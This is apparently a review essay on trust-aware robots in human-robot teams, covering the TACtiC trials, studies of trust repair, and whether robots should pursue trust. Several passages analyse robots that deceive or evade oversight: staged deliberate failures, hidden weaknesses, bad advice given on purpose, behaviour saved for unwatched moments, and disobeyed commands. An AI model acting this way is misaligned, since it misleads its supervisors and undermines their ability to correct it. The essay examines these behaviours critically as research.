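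It's also unclear which kind of trust a model should estimate. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), which is about AI systems that explain their decisions, argues that questionnaires capture trust as an attitude better than behaviour does. In the block-building study described earlier, Guo and colleagues measured trust with both ratings and an economic game, and the two measures already differed significantly before the work began. A model calibrated against one may therefore not predict the other. Both measures also rose more in high-workload tasks than in low-workload ones, so a model that ignores workload leaves out something that affects trust.

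A useful test would be to vary the time or effort a takeover requires without changing the robot. As in the earlier break-even example, a sensible supervisor would take over less often if re-engagement became slower. A good estimate of trust shouldn't change as a result, but OPTIMo's would probably rise because its equations have no term for that time or effort.

This weakness becomes more serious when the robot acts on its estimate of trust. If the robot changes its behaviour and takeovers become rarer, OPTIMo's estimate will tend to rise, even if the supervisor has merely given up correcting the robot. To find out whether such a robot earns more trust, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on takeovers.

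## Does a robot that reacts to lost trust make the team more efficient?

In the last two McGill trials, Xu had robots act on OPTIMo's trust estimates and asked participants to rate their trust after each session. Under Xu's strategy, called Trust-Aware Conservative Control (TACtiC), the robot responds to a sharp drop in trust by slowing down and steering more smoothly until trust recovers.

### How the robot reacts

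TACtiC responds to recent changes in trust, not to its level. Every three seconds, the software compares the latest estimate, t̂_k, with the five before it, which cover 15 seconds. The difference is called the trust shift:

δ_k = t̂_k − max(t̂_{k−5}, …, t̂_{k−1}) if trust has just fallen

δ_k = t̂_k − min(t̂_{k−5}, …, t̂_{k−1}) if trust has just risen

If the estimate hasn't changed, the trust shift stays the same. Xu chose 15 seconds because that was roughly the time between takeovers in the earlier study.

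The robot slows down when the trust shift falls below a negative threshold and returns to normal when it rises above a positive one. Both thresholds are set for each person. The negative threshold is the median of the largest drops during each takeover in that person's training sessions. The positive threshold is the median of the largest rises between a takeover and the next "trust gained" press.

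Suppose a supervisor's thresholds are −0.02 and +0.02, and the last five estimates were 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.81. If the next estimate is 0.79, the trust shift is −0.03 and the robot slows down. If trust then rises to 0.80, the shift is only +0.01, so the robot stays slow. At 0.82 the shift reaches +0.03 and the robot resumes normal driving. The robot can miss a gradual decline. If trust falls by 0.003 every three seconds, it never drops by more than 0.015 within the window, but it falls by 0.6 in ten minutes.

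While slowed, the robot also blends each steering command y_k with the previous smoothed one:

ȳ_k = a·ȳ_{k−1} + (1 − a)·y_k, where a = e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the time between commands and τ determines how slowly the steering responds. If the software suddenly commands a sharper turn, the robot makes 63% of the change in τ seconds and 95% in 3τ.

Xu considered two problems: jitter caused by blurry images, which smoothing reduces, and travel in the wrong direction, which the supervisor has to correct. Xu expected that slowing would look like hesitation and prompt the supervisor to take over. Slowing also limits how far the robot goes off course before the supervisor reacts. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres in the wrong direction if its supervisor needs three seconds to react, but only 18 metres at 60% speed. Prompt corrections leave less to undo, so encouraging people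 to step in sooner could reduce the total time they spend steering.

The thresholds don't fit this purpose very well. Because they come from drops in trust during takeovers, the robot may often switch to its slow state when the supervisor is already steering. The altered commands reach the motors only after the supervisor lets go, so in those cases slowing can't prompt the takeover, though it does make the robot resume more gently.

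### The simulator study

Xu recruited 46 people from McGill's School of Computer Science, 38 of whom studied or worked in robotics. After five sessions that provided data for their personal trust models, they supervised three versions of the simulated drone over a highway, a forest path and a coastline. Xu varied the order and labelled the versions only A, B and C. All three used APEX to learn from takeovers. One reacted strongly to lost trust, one mildly, and the baseline not at all.

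| Compared with the baseline | Strong reaction | Mild reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed while slowed | 60% of normal | 80% of normal |
| Smoothing time τ | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Average coverage | Higher | Higher |
| Average takeover share | Lower | Lower |
| Perceived effort to collaborate | Higher | Higher |
| Average trust rating | Lower | Higher |

None of these four outcomes differed significantly in size between the versions. Xu points out that the robots behaved identically except during short periods after a loss of trust, which would make any difference over a whole session smaller.

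Xu then combined the outcomes into two rankings, an objective one based on coverage and takeovers and a subjective one based on perceived effort and trust. The mild version came first in both, as Xu had predicted. The Friedman test gave p = 0.061 for the objective ranking and p = 0.003 for the subjective one. The mild version also came out ahead in the follow-up test on the subjective ranking.

Xu considers both predictions confirmed, but the objective result is significant only at the looser 10% level. Agreement between participants was also weak. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, works out at 0.13 for the subjective ranking and 0.06 for the objective one. Xu also mentions participants whose task performance improved by more than 50%, but the largest gain among 46 noisy comparisons will usually look impressive even if the typical gain is small.

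Still, the higher average coverage is notable because the sessions had a time limit. A drone that spent a fifth of its session at 60% speed would fly 8% less far than one at full speed, so it would have to follow the boundary better to cover more of the course.

The results for the strong version fit poorly with Xu's theory, which predicts that trust rises with performance. On average, this version covered more ground than the baseline and needed less steering, yet people trusted it least. Many participants recognised its efforts to maintain teamwork but found its very low speed and delayed reactions frustrating. The differences between versions could be due to chance, so they don't refute the theory, but they do suggest that a team can become more efficient without the supervisor trusting the robot more.

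The scoring may help explain the split. Takeovers earned points at a tenth of the normal rate, so a drone following the boundary at 60% speed scored six times as fast as a person steering it at full speed. Even someone who disliked the strong version had a good reason not to take over. The same rule applied to all three versions, so it can't by itself explain why the reacting robots did better. However, supervisors who lose nothing by steering might take over from a slow robot much more often.

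### The vehicle trial

Twelve of the same people, all active in robotics research, later rode in the SL-Commander around the one-kilometre gravel loop. After a practice lap with the baseline, they completed one lap with the mild version and one with the baseline, in random order.

Teams finished faster on average with the mild version and rated it higher for trust and collaboration, but takeover shares were about the same. No difference was statistically significant. The combined rankings gave p = 0.56 for the objective outcomes and p = 0.25 for the subjective ones. With two robots and 12 people, these p-values correspond to the mild version ranking higher for seven people on the objective outcomes and eight on the subjective ones. If chance alone decided the rankings, the mild version would rank higher for at least eight of the 12 people about 19% of the time.

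Completion time also depended on the passengers, who could raise or lower the car's speed with two buttons. Many were visibly stressed during the practice lap and drove most of it at 2–6 km/h, and only four later reached the 20 km/h limit. Differences in completion time could therefore partly reflect how bold the passengers were, and not only how well the robot performed.

The software also used these buttons to estimate trust, because Xu had noticed that people slowed the car after abrupt movements and sped it up once it was driving well. It counted slowing down as a report of lost trust, so a passenger who slowed the car only because of the water-filled ditch could have caused the robot to slow down further. The trust models also came from the simulator study, and their typical error in predicting trust ratings rose from 0.14 in the simulator to 0.21 in the car. Both problems may have made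 the robot react at the wrong moments.

Xu suspects that the narrow passages, nearby obstacles and passengers' caution kept takeovers frequent with both versions. This explanation is plausible, but the simulator study remains the main evidence for TACtiC.

### Is it the trust or the slowing?

No robot in either trial slowed down at moments unrelated to trust, so the reacting versions may have done better just because they sometimes flew more slowly and steered more smoothly. Xu doesn't test this explanation, but some participants praised the reacting robots for following the curvy coastline without turning into every little inlet, which supports it. Smoother steering would have that effect regardless of what triggered it.

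Testing two more versions of the robot would help separate the explanations. One could slow down whenever its software failed to find a boundary, which requires no model of the supervisor. The other could copy the timing of its slow periods from another participant's session, so that it slowed just as often but not in response to its own supervisor. If the trust-triggered robot outperformed both, that would be good evidence that estimating trust helps.

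Another weakness of the subjective result is that participants could guess when a robot was reacting to their trust. Xu told them that only some of the robots would do so. The screen didn't show when it was happening, but someone could press "trust lost" and then see the drone slow down. Half of the subjective ranking came from ratings of how hard the robot was trying to collaborate, so some participants may have rated a robot higher for visibly responding to them, even if the response didn't help.

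The participants' background also matters. Roboticists may be quicker than other people to see a slowdown as a request for help, or more patient with a prototype. People who don't know why a robot has slowed might think it has another fault.

### Other robots that act on trust

Few other experiments have measured how a trust-aware robot affects the team's work. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, had 16 students lead two simulated robots in a search-and-rescue game. The player could send a robot to a building, but the robot could decline if it considered another job more urgent. Its autonomy level was

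L = 1 − P(the robot obeys when it disagrees)

In the baseline condition, L was set from the trust that the player reported after practising, and then stayed fixed. In the other condition, the robots inferred trust from the timing and type of the player's commands and adjusted L during the game. They also tried to build or repair trust when it was low at the start or dropped suddenly. For example, before disobeying a command, a robot might explain its reason and ask for confirmation, or give the estimated probability of danger.

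The trust-aware robots succeeded in nearly every game, significantly more often than the baseline (p < 0.001), and the players sent fewer commands (p < 0.05). Successful games took about as long in both conditions. All 16 players preferred the trust-aware robots, though two wanted a manual override.

These gains are larger than TACtiC's, but the game favoured disobedient robots. To succeed, the team had to prevent a gas explosion, and only the robots could detect the leak. Players tended to have little trust in the robots at first, so the baseline robots would often have obeyed people who lacked crucial information. Greater autonomy could have improved the results even without repairing trust. The explanations could also have helped by telling players about the danger. Li and Zhang changed autonomy and communication together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

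A robot can also try to build trust before it risks losing any. In the experiments in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot handled bottles, a can and a glass while a person decided whether to intervene. It used a POMDP, a method for planning when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot started with the low-risk bottles and left the glass until last, because people who didn't yet trust it were more likely to stop it from handling something fragile.

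Compared with a robot that ignored trust, a real robot using this plan eliminated interventions on the can and reduced those on the glass by 71%. The team also earned a significantly higher total reward. This is better evidence than TACtiC's that modelling trust can help, although the method builds trust instead of repairing it. The benefit came from choosing the order of the work, which a robot following a coastline can't do.

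*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) measured efficiency by total cost, which was the cost of the robot's plan plus the cost of the participant's monitoring. It compared a trust-aware robot with one that always behaved as people would expect, even when this was inefficient, and one that chose its behaviour at random. Total cost was significantly lower with the trust-aware robot than with either of the others, but trust grew faster with the robot that always behaved as expected. As with TACtiC's strong version, the robots ranked differently on trust than on efficiency.

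### Apologies, explanations and corrections

Most research on trust repair examines what a robot should say or do after a mistake, and the average benefit appears to be small. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. It pooled 22 studies that compared repair with no repair, with 3,763 participants in total. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood described the overall effect as too small to be "practically meaningful".

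Correcting the mistake seems more promising and is also closest to what happens after a takeover. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed 252 people ten-second videos of a simulated robot arm making errors such as reaching for the wrong place. (Ruijiao Luo's work at Kent State University is separate from HIL-SERL.) Participants objected in their own words, then rated their trust before and after seeing a correction. Average ratings rose from between 1.3 and 1.6 to about 4.2 on a five-point scale. The team put the recovery at 73% of a preset starting level.

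However, participants rated only successful corrections. The software that interpreted their objections avoided failure only 67% of the time, so a supervisor using it would regularly see it fail again. The study measured self-reported trust, not the team's efficiency, and had no group that watched the robot continue without a correction.

A robot's apology can restore some trust even if the robot doesn't correct its failure. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, regaining 44% of the loss. In the counting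 task, trust regained 38% of the loss.

Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, which makes sense because an apology provides no evidence that the next delivery will succeed. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Naderi and colleagues asked whether people would delegate again, but didn't measure the team's efficiency. Everyone received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

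Trust can recover without an apology or explanation. In a firefighting game in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a robot refused to help 38 players at a critical moment because it was evacuating someone else. It told half of them only that it was busy and gave the others the reason. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it.

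The robot returned after 30 seconds in both conditions, so the 1.7-point difference between the conditions is a better estimate of the explanation's benefit than the total recovery. That difference may still partly reflect politeness, since a bare "I'm busy" could annoy people. Webb and colleagues measured trust but not how well the players fought the fires.

How well an explanation restores trust also depends on its content. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people followed a partner through a simulated military mission and ran into a hazard. The partner's perceived ability, goodwill and integrity all recovered when it explained that it had failed to detect the threat, but only its perceived ability recovered when it explained that it had knowingly chosen the faster and riskier route. A robot that admits to putting the mission ahead of its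 supervisor's safety may therefore regain the supervisor's confidence in its skill but not in its priorities.

People also differ in how they respond. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study of apologies, denials and compensation, found that people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies. Apologies could therefore work less well on the supervisors who most need persuading. Denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation. Like the other apology and explanation experiments, the study focused on people's attitudes, not on how much work the team completed.

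A team can sometimes keep working well while trust is low. Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025), in *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, gave nine people a wearable gripper that sometimes stopped before it had closed properly. The wearer could finish the grasp by moving their wrist. When errors were frequent, trust fell and people used their own muscles more, but they completed the task without dropping objects. Trust recovered once the gripper became reliable again. The study is small, but it suggests that an easy takeover can keep errors from spoiling the task while reliable performance restores trust.

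*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) shows that a trust rating can miss a great deal. In the experiment, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. In one condition, the robot did nothing after a failure. In another, it apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, but left the person to fix it. In the third, it explained the failure, apologised and, if it had misplaced or missed a piece, corrected the mistake itself.

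Both kinds of apology led to higher trust than silence after misplaced or missed pieces, but not after the robot froze for 15 seconds. Trust didn't differ significantly between the robot that left the repair to the person and the one that made the repair itself. Who makes the repair matters for the team's workload, though, because the first robot gives the person an extra job. Tabatabaei and colleagues measured only trust and perceived intelligence, so the experiment doesn't show how much work the robot's corrections saved.

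## Is trust the right thing for a robot to pursue?

Most trust-repair experiments count higher trust as a success, but whether higher trust helps the team depends on how the supervisor acts on it. In Xu's proposal, more trust means more delegation, fewer takeovers and less work for the supervisor, and the robot can react when trust drops. Lee and See explain that trust has this influence because it guides people's reliance on automation when they can't fully understand the machine or the situation.

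Constant takeovers can also prolong distrust of a good robot. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Min Chen and colleagues asked 222 people online to rate their trust in a robot arm after each object it tried to clear from a table. Trust rose when people let the robot try and it succeeded, but stayed the same or fell slightly when they took over.

These are good reasons for a reliable robot to seek trust, but they don't apply to every robot. Suppose a supervisor overrates a robot. A robot that tries to maximise trust will make the error worse, while one that tries to match trust to its reliability will lower trust. A robot that tries to maximise the team's performance will raise or lower trust, depending on which improves performance more. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats calibrated trust as the ideal because it avoids both misuse and disuse.

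### When does more trust pay?

An invented example shows when extra trust helps. Suppose that a robot's success is worth 10 points, a failure that nobody notices costs 20, and a task done by hand yields 7 after subtracting the supervisor's effort. If the robot succeeds with probability p, delegating yields on average

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Delegating a task yields more than the 7 points from not delegating it only if the robot's reliability, p, is above 90%. At 95% reliability, delegating yields 8.5 points, so each extra task the supervisor delegates out of trust gains the team 1.5 points. At 80%, it yields 4, so each extra task loses 3. If the supervisor delegated 50 more tasks because of an apology, the team would gain 75 points with the 95% reliable robot and lose 150 with the 80% reliable one. Takeover share would fall in both cases, so it couldn't be used to detect the loss.

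The supervisor can also delegate a task and watch. Suppose that watching takes 2 points off the score for each task, and that a supervisor who watches always catches a failure in time to do the task by hand. Delegating and watching then yields 10p + 7(1 − p) − 2 = 3p + 5 points.

| Robot's reliability | Do it by hand | Delegate and watch | Delegate without watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 6.8 | −2 |
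| 80% | 7 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 95% | 7 | 7.85 | 8.5 |

Delegating to the robot while watching it is best when its reliability is between about 67% and 93%. Lee and See likewise note that reliance is often a matter of degree. The supervisor should trust a robot that is 80% reliable enough to let it work, but not enough to stop watching it. Raising trust helps up to that point, but raising it further lowers the team's score by 3.4 points per task.

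Trust doesn't have to match reliability exactly. Someone who thinks the 80% robot succeeds 70% or 90% of the time will still make the right choice. This supports the "trust satisficing" that Webb and Hunt proposed in 2026, as long as "enough" trust has an upper limit too. Accurate trust matters more when the stakes change. For example, if the penalty for an unnoticed failure were 50 points instead of 20, even the 95% robot would be worth watching.

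### Trust as a means to performance

Chen and colleagues designed their robot to maximise the team's total reward, and to influence trust only when that helped. The table held three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and each outcome earned a fixed reward:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

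The robot estimated the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and updated the estimate after each object. It left the glass until last, and people took over from it less often than from a robot that ignored trust, which started with the glass because it had the highest reward.

In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-aware robot had 54% fewer takeovers on the can and 31% fewer on the glass. Its average reward was 0.4 standard deviations higher (p = 0.006). With a real robot and 20 people, the difference in reward was 1.5 standard deviations (p = 0.004).

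However, average trust followed a similar course with both robots. The trust-aware robot did better because it attempted the glass after people had come to trust it. A robot that always handled the least risky objects first might have done equally well without estimating trust, but Chen and colleagues didn't test such a robot.

Their data also give only weak evidence that trust helps to predict takeovers. Adding trust to their model of people's decisions raised its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.40 to −153.37, but it also added at least three parameters. The two models are roughly tied under the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

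The robot never failed in these two experiments, so every takeover was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should take over. The simulation compared a robot that maximised reward with one that maximised trust.

The trust-maximising robot protected trust by hiding its main weakness. It went for the glass first, and since people tend to take over from a robot they don't yet know, they would probably never see it drop the glass.

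The reward-maximising robot started with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person took over, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went for the glass on its third turn, without failing on purpose. If the person let it try, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the reward-maximising robot averaged −1.33 points and the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.67. Maximising trust was therefore worse for the team, but only by 0.1 standard deviations.

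The deliberate failures also depended on the bottles being worth little. Chen and colleagues had cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so failing with all three lost only 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. At the original reward, the same failures would lose 3 points and would have to make a takeover about 38 percentage points more likely to be worthwhile.

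A warning would be simpler than a staged failure, but this robot arm couldn't speak. Chen and colleagues also argue that people may ignore warnings after a long run of success, as drivers may do with Tesla's Autopilot. That is a fair point, but the model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. A supervisor who discovered the trick might also start to ignore failures, no longer treating them as evidence of what the robot can do. The robot wasn't given the option to leave the glass for the person. Leaving it would have avoided both the breakage and the deception.

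### A robot that prefers distrust

In some conditions, a robot that maximises performance can benefit from making a distrustful person trust it less. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. (Guo and Yang also built the model described earlier that keeps running scores for a robot's successes and failures.) The robot scanned each site and advised the person whether to wear protective gear. The penalty for wearing gear was 61 points if there was a threat and 50 if there wasn't, mostly for lost time. The penalty for going without it was 110 points if there was a threat and 6 if there wasn't. Wearing gear was therefore the better choice if the chance of a threat was above about 47%.

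In the "reverse psychology" model, a person whose trust is t follows the robot's advice with probability t and otherwise does the opposite. If trust is 0.8, good advice leads to the right choice 80% of the time. If trust is 0.2, bad advice leads to the right choice just as often. The robot has the least influence when trust is near 0.5, because the person is about equally likely to follow the advice or reject it. When trust starts low, the robot can do best by giving bad advice, which lowers trust further and makes the person's response more predictable.

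To prevent this, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice proved correct. At site k, the bonus was

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

Trust was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last, so the robot had a reason to build it early. The results below are averages over 10,000 simulated missions in which trust started at 0.33 and the robot detected threats accurately. In every case, the robot assumed that people who rejected its advice would do the opposite.

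| What people did when they rejected advice | Performance only | With the trust bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite | −768 (final trust 0.22) | −833 (final trust 0.35) |
| What they thought best | −809 (final trust 0.22) | −763 (final trust 0.35) |

The trust-seeking bonus hurt the team when the robot's model of people was right and helped when it was wrong. This is a practical argument for trust-seeking, since a robot's model of its supervisor will often be wrong. But a better model helped more than the bonus did. A robot that correctly expected people to use their own judgement scored −711 without the bonus. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus made little difference.

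Guo and colleagues tested no human participants, and their evidence that people do the opposite of what they are told comes from studies of how people interact with each other. A supervisor who takes over usually steers where they think best, not opposite to the robot. In simulations where the robot expected people to do what they thought best, it had no reason to lower trust. Reverse psychology is therefore a smaller concern for Xu's teams than the staged failures in Chen and colleagues' simulation, where people simply took over.

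### Limiting the price of trust

Adding a trust bonus raises the question of how much performance the robot should sacrifice for it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, let the designer set a maximum loss, ε. In each round, the robot receives its task reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the round, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ, called a potential function, gives each situation a value. When we add up the discounted bonuses over N rounds, the middle terms cancel and leave

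γᴺΦ(final situation) − Φ(initial situation)

The initial situation is the same whatever the robot does, so only the final one can affect its choices. Guo and colleagues set Φ = cα, where α is the running score for the robot's successes. If each success adds w to that score, the final scores of two strategies can differ by at most Nw. They therefore choose

c = ε / (γᴺNw)

With this value, the total bonus differs by at most ε between any two strategies, so the robot never gives up more than ε of its expected task reward to gain trust.

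They tested this in a similar search mission. At the first site, the robot estimated a 6% chance of a threat, so good advice was to leave the gear off. With ε = 0, the robot gave bad advice whenever trust was below about 0.5. With ε = 30, it gave good advice in some of these cases, and with ε = 300, in most of them.

In this model, α rises only when the robot's advice is correct, so the bonus effectively rewards accuracy. A real supervisor's trust can also rise after an apology, as in the repair experiments described earlier. If the bonus were based on measured trust, a robot could earn some of it by apologising without improving. The limit ε caps the predicted loss of task reward, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor's trust is deserved.

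Guo and colleagues also describe a version for calibration, which rewards the robot for moving trust toward a target t*, but they didn't simulate it. In their model, trust falls only when the robot performs badly. If trust were above the target, the robot could earn the reward only by giving bad advice, much like the staged failures with the bottles. A better version would let the robot lower trust by reporting its reliability. The designer would also need to know that reliability to choose the target.

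A good robot also has a legitimate reason to seek trust when people give failures too much weight, because calibration then means raising trust. In the 2021 simulations, a failure counted twice as much as a success. With those weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 93% of the time would settle at 0.87. If the supervisor treated 0.87 as the chance of success, in the earlier payoff example they would do a task by hand instead of delegating it unwatched, and would lose 0.9 points each time.

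### Earning trust to work unwatched

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahra Zahedi and colleagues designed a robot that uses its supervisor's trust to reduce monitoring. The robot can take the route its supervisor expects or a more efficient one that looks wrong to them. A supervisor who sees the more efficient route may stop the robot, even if the route would work. The robot therefore takes the expected route when trust is in the lower half of the scale and the more efficient one when trust is in the upper half, because the supervisor is then less likely to be watching.

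The planning model also assumes that a supervisor who doesn't watch the robot work, but later learns that it reached its goal, will trust it more.

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people for ten rounds with a simulated robot. In each round, people could watch the robot or label images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot succeeded and lost 200 if it failed. If they were watching, they could stop the robot and receive 50. From these rules, we calculate that labelling images earned more points on average when the robot's chance of success was above 60%. The scoring therefore encouraged people to leave the robot unwatched even if it failed almost 40% of the time.

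Monitoring was closely related to trust in the comparison groups. People watched in about 72% of rounds at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. If a fault recurred in every task and the supervisor decided independently each time whether to watch, the supervisor would first be watching after an average of 1.4 tasks at the lowest trust level (1/0.72) and 4.3 at the highest (1/0.23).

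The trust-aware robot's total cost averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always took the expected route. Most of this difference probably came from one task, which people received when their trust was highest. On that task, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the lower-cost route had a cost of 19. On the other three tasks, the difference was between 2 and 9. The experiment shows that avoiding unnecessary supervision can greatly reduce total cost when the supervisor's expectations are very costly to meet, but the size of the reduction is a poor guide to what would happen on other tasks.

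The analysis also excluded people who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how people react to the robot's routes, but it leaves out the people who supervised least, who matter most for judging the effect on oversight.

A robot that saves its most surprising behaviour for when nobody is likely to be watching is harder for the supervisor to correct. This spares the supervisor some unnecessary work if the robot's map is right. But if the map is wrong, the robot is most likely to act on the error when nobody can stop it, and it misses corrections it could learn from.

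Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a correct model of the task. If the model may be wrong, they suggest that the robot should allow for the chance of failing unobserved and attach a large penalty to it, so that it doesn't build complete trust when this isn't warranted. That would help with errors the robot knows it might make, but not with those to which it assigns no probability. Occasional checks at random times would help with both, because the robot couldn't predict when the supervisor was watching.

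### How far do these objections apply to Xu's robots?

Xu addressed a narrower problem, in which the supervisor trusted the robot too little, the robot shared the supervisor's goals, and trust concerned only the robot's competence. Xu says the framework currently targets a lack of trust and leaves detecting and correcting excessive trust to future work.

Xu's robots also followed a fixed rule instead of searching for whatever strategy would maximise trust. When trust dropped, they slowed down and steered more smoothly. This rule can't lead a robot to hide its weaknesses or fail on purpose, and if slowing down prompts the supervisor to step in, it even makes correction easier. As described earlier, the version that reacted most strongly was efficient but least trusted, so this behaviour can help the team without increasing trust.

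However, the rule responds only to lost trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes how people can defer to a system even when they have evidence it is wrong. If a supervisor sees a drone drifting out to sea and assumes it must have a reason, their trust doesn't fall, so Xu's robot carries on as before. To catch such cases, a robot would need an independent estimate of its reliability to compare with its supervisor's trust.

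Xu also proposed persuading some people to stop taking over, because several participants kept steering even when the robot followed the boundary very well. Xu suggested that a robot could detect this by comparing their takeovers with OPTIMo's predictions, or by checking whether its own commands would have nearly matched theirs. Comparing commands seems better, because an unexpected takeover may only mean that OPTIMo's prediction was wrong. Even matching commands don't prove that a takeover was pointless, since someone driving beside a ditch may reasonably want to be ready for an error.

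One persuasion technique Xu mentions is asymmetric dominance, adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one to make the existing one look more attractive. This might persuade a supervisor to delegate without giving them any information about the robot, and it would work equally well for a robot that deserved less trust. Showing the supervisor how closely the robot's commands matched their own would give them a reason to delegate only when the robot was doing well.

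### Adapting to workload instead

If the aim is to reduce the supervisor's workload, a robot could measure workload directly instead of trying to influence it through trust. In the doctoral dissertation *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture*, Heard developed an algorithm that estimates overall workload and five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. Its estimates were accurate on data from two studies, one with a person supervising and one with a person and robot working as peers. Separating the components matters because they call for different kinds of help. For example, if a supervisor has too much to look at, a spoken alert may be better than another warning on the screen.

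In *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019), Teo and colleagues tested whether the timing of a robot's help matters. The robot used several physiological measures to decide when to help its human teammate, without waiting for a command. People's bodies respond differently to the same workload, so the system used a separate model for each person. Performance improved more with this help than with help that the experimenters imposed. Xu's trials lacked such a comparison.

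Workload also affects when delegating is worthwhile. In the invented example, suppose the supervisor is so busy that doing a task by hand yields only 3 points instead of 7. Delegating without watching then beats manual work if the robot is at least 77% reliable, instead of 90%. The 80% robot, which yields 4 points unwatched, is now worth using when the supervisor has no time to watch it. The robot hasn't changed, and the supervisor doesn't need to trust it more than before.

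But measuring workload can't show whether the robot is good enough to help. A robot that is 70% reliable yields only 1 point when it works unwatched, so taking on more tasks whenever its supervisor was busy would make matters worse. Low workload could also mean either that the supervisor has everything under control or that they have stopped paying attention.

A robot with good estimates of its own reliability and the supervisor's workload could work out whether a task should be done by hand, delegated under supervision or left to the robot. An estimate of the supervisor's trust would then help it predict whether they would accept that arrangement, and whether they first needed better information about what the robot can do.

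## Should the robot ask for help instead of waiting to be corrected?

A robot that can estimate its own reliability can stop and ask for help instead of waiting for its supervisor to spot a mistake. In human-gated teams such as Xu's, the supervisor has to watch the robot constantly. In a robot-gated team, the supervisor can do other work until the robot asks for help, but the robot has to detect when it is about to fail.

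### What requests cost

In the earlier payoff example, a success was worth 10 points, an unnoticed failure cost 20, and doing the task by hand yielded 7. Suppose that answering a request takes off one more point because it interrupts the supervisor's other work. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | Robot would have succeeded | Robot would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | Needless request: 6 | Needed request: 6 |
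| Robot tries | Success: 10 | Missed failure: −20 |

Asking needlessly leaves the team 4 points worse off, and failing without asking leaves it 26 points worse off, so the robot should sometimes ask even when it will probably succeed. If the robot's chance of failing is q, the team averages 10 − 30q points when the robot tries, and asking is better when q is above 13%.

Suppose a robot is 80% reliable and asks for help on a fifth of the tasks it would have completed alone. If it catches 90% of its failures in advance, the team averages 8.0 points per task, compared with 7.4 when the supervisor watches everything. If it catches only 70%, the average falls to 7.0. Relying on the robot to ask for help scores higher than watching everything only if the robot catches more than about 78% of its failures.

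A one-point penalty may be too small once the switching delays described earlier are included. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) modifies an existing robot-gated method to reduce the number of switches. The example also assumes that requests come in time. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that a late request can lead to long stoppages or an irreversible failure. A fixed-wing drone, for example, can't stop and wait for its supervisor as a robot arm usually can.

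### Asking before the supervisor interrupts

Asking for help can also prevent an interruption. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot arm on a mobile base that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask the supervisor to collect it with a joystick. If the robot tried, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and collect the object instead. Attempts succeeded 97% of the time when the path to the object was clear and 75% when an obstacle blocked it. The team earned 3 points for a success, 1 for a request for help and 0 for an interruption, and lost 4 for a failure.

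The researchers recruited 39 students for the first experiment and excluded six for reasons such as constantly checking their phones, which left 33. Each student supervised 71 tasks, and the robot asked for help at random on 10% of the easy tasks and 33% of the hard ones.

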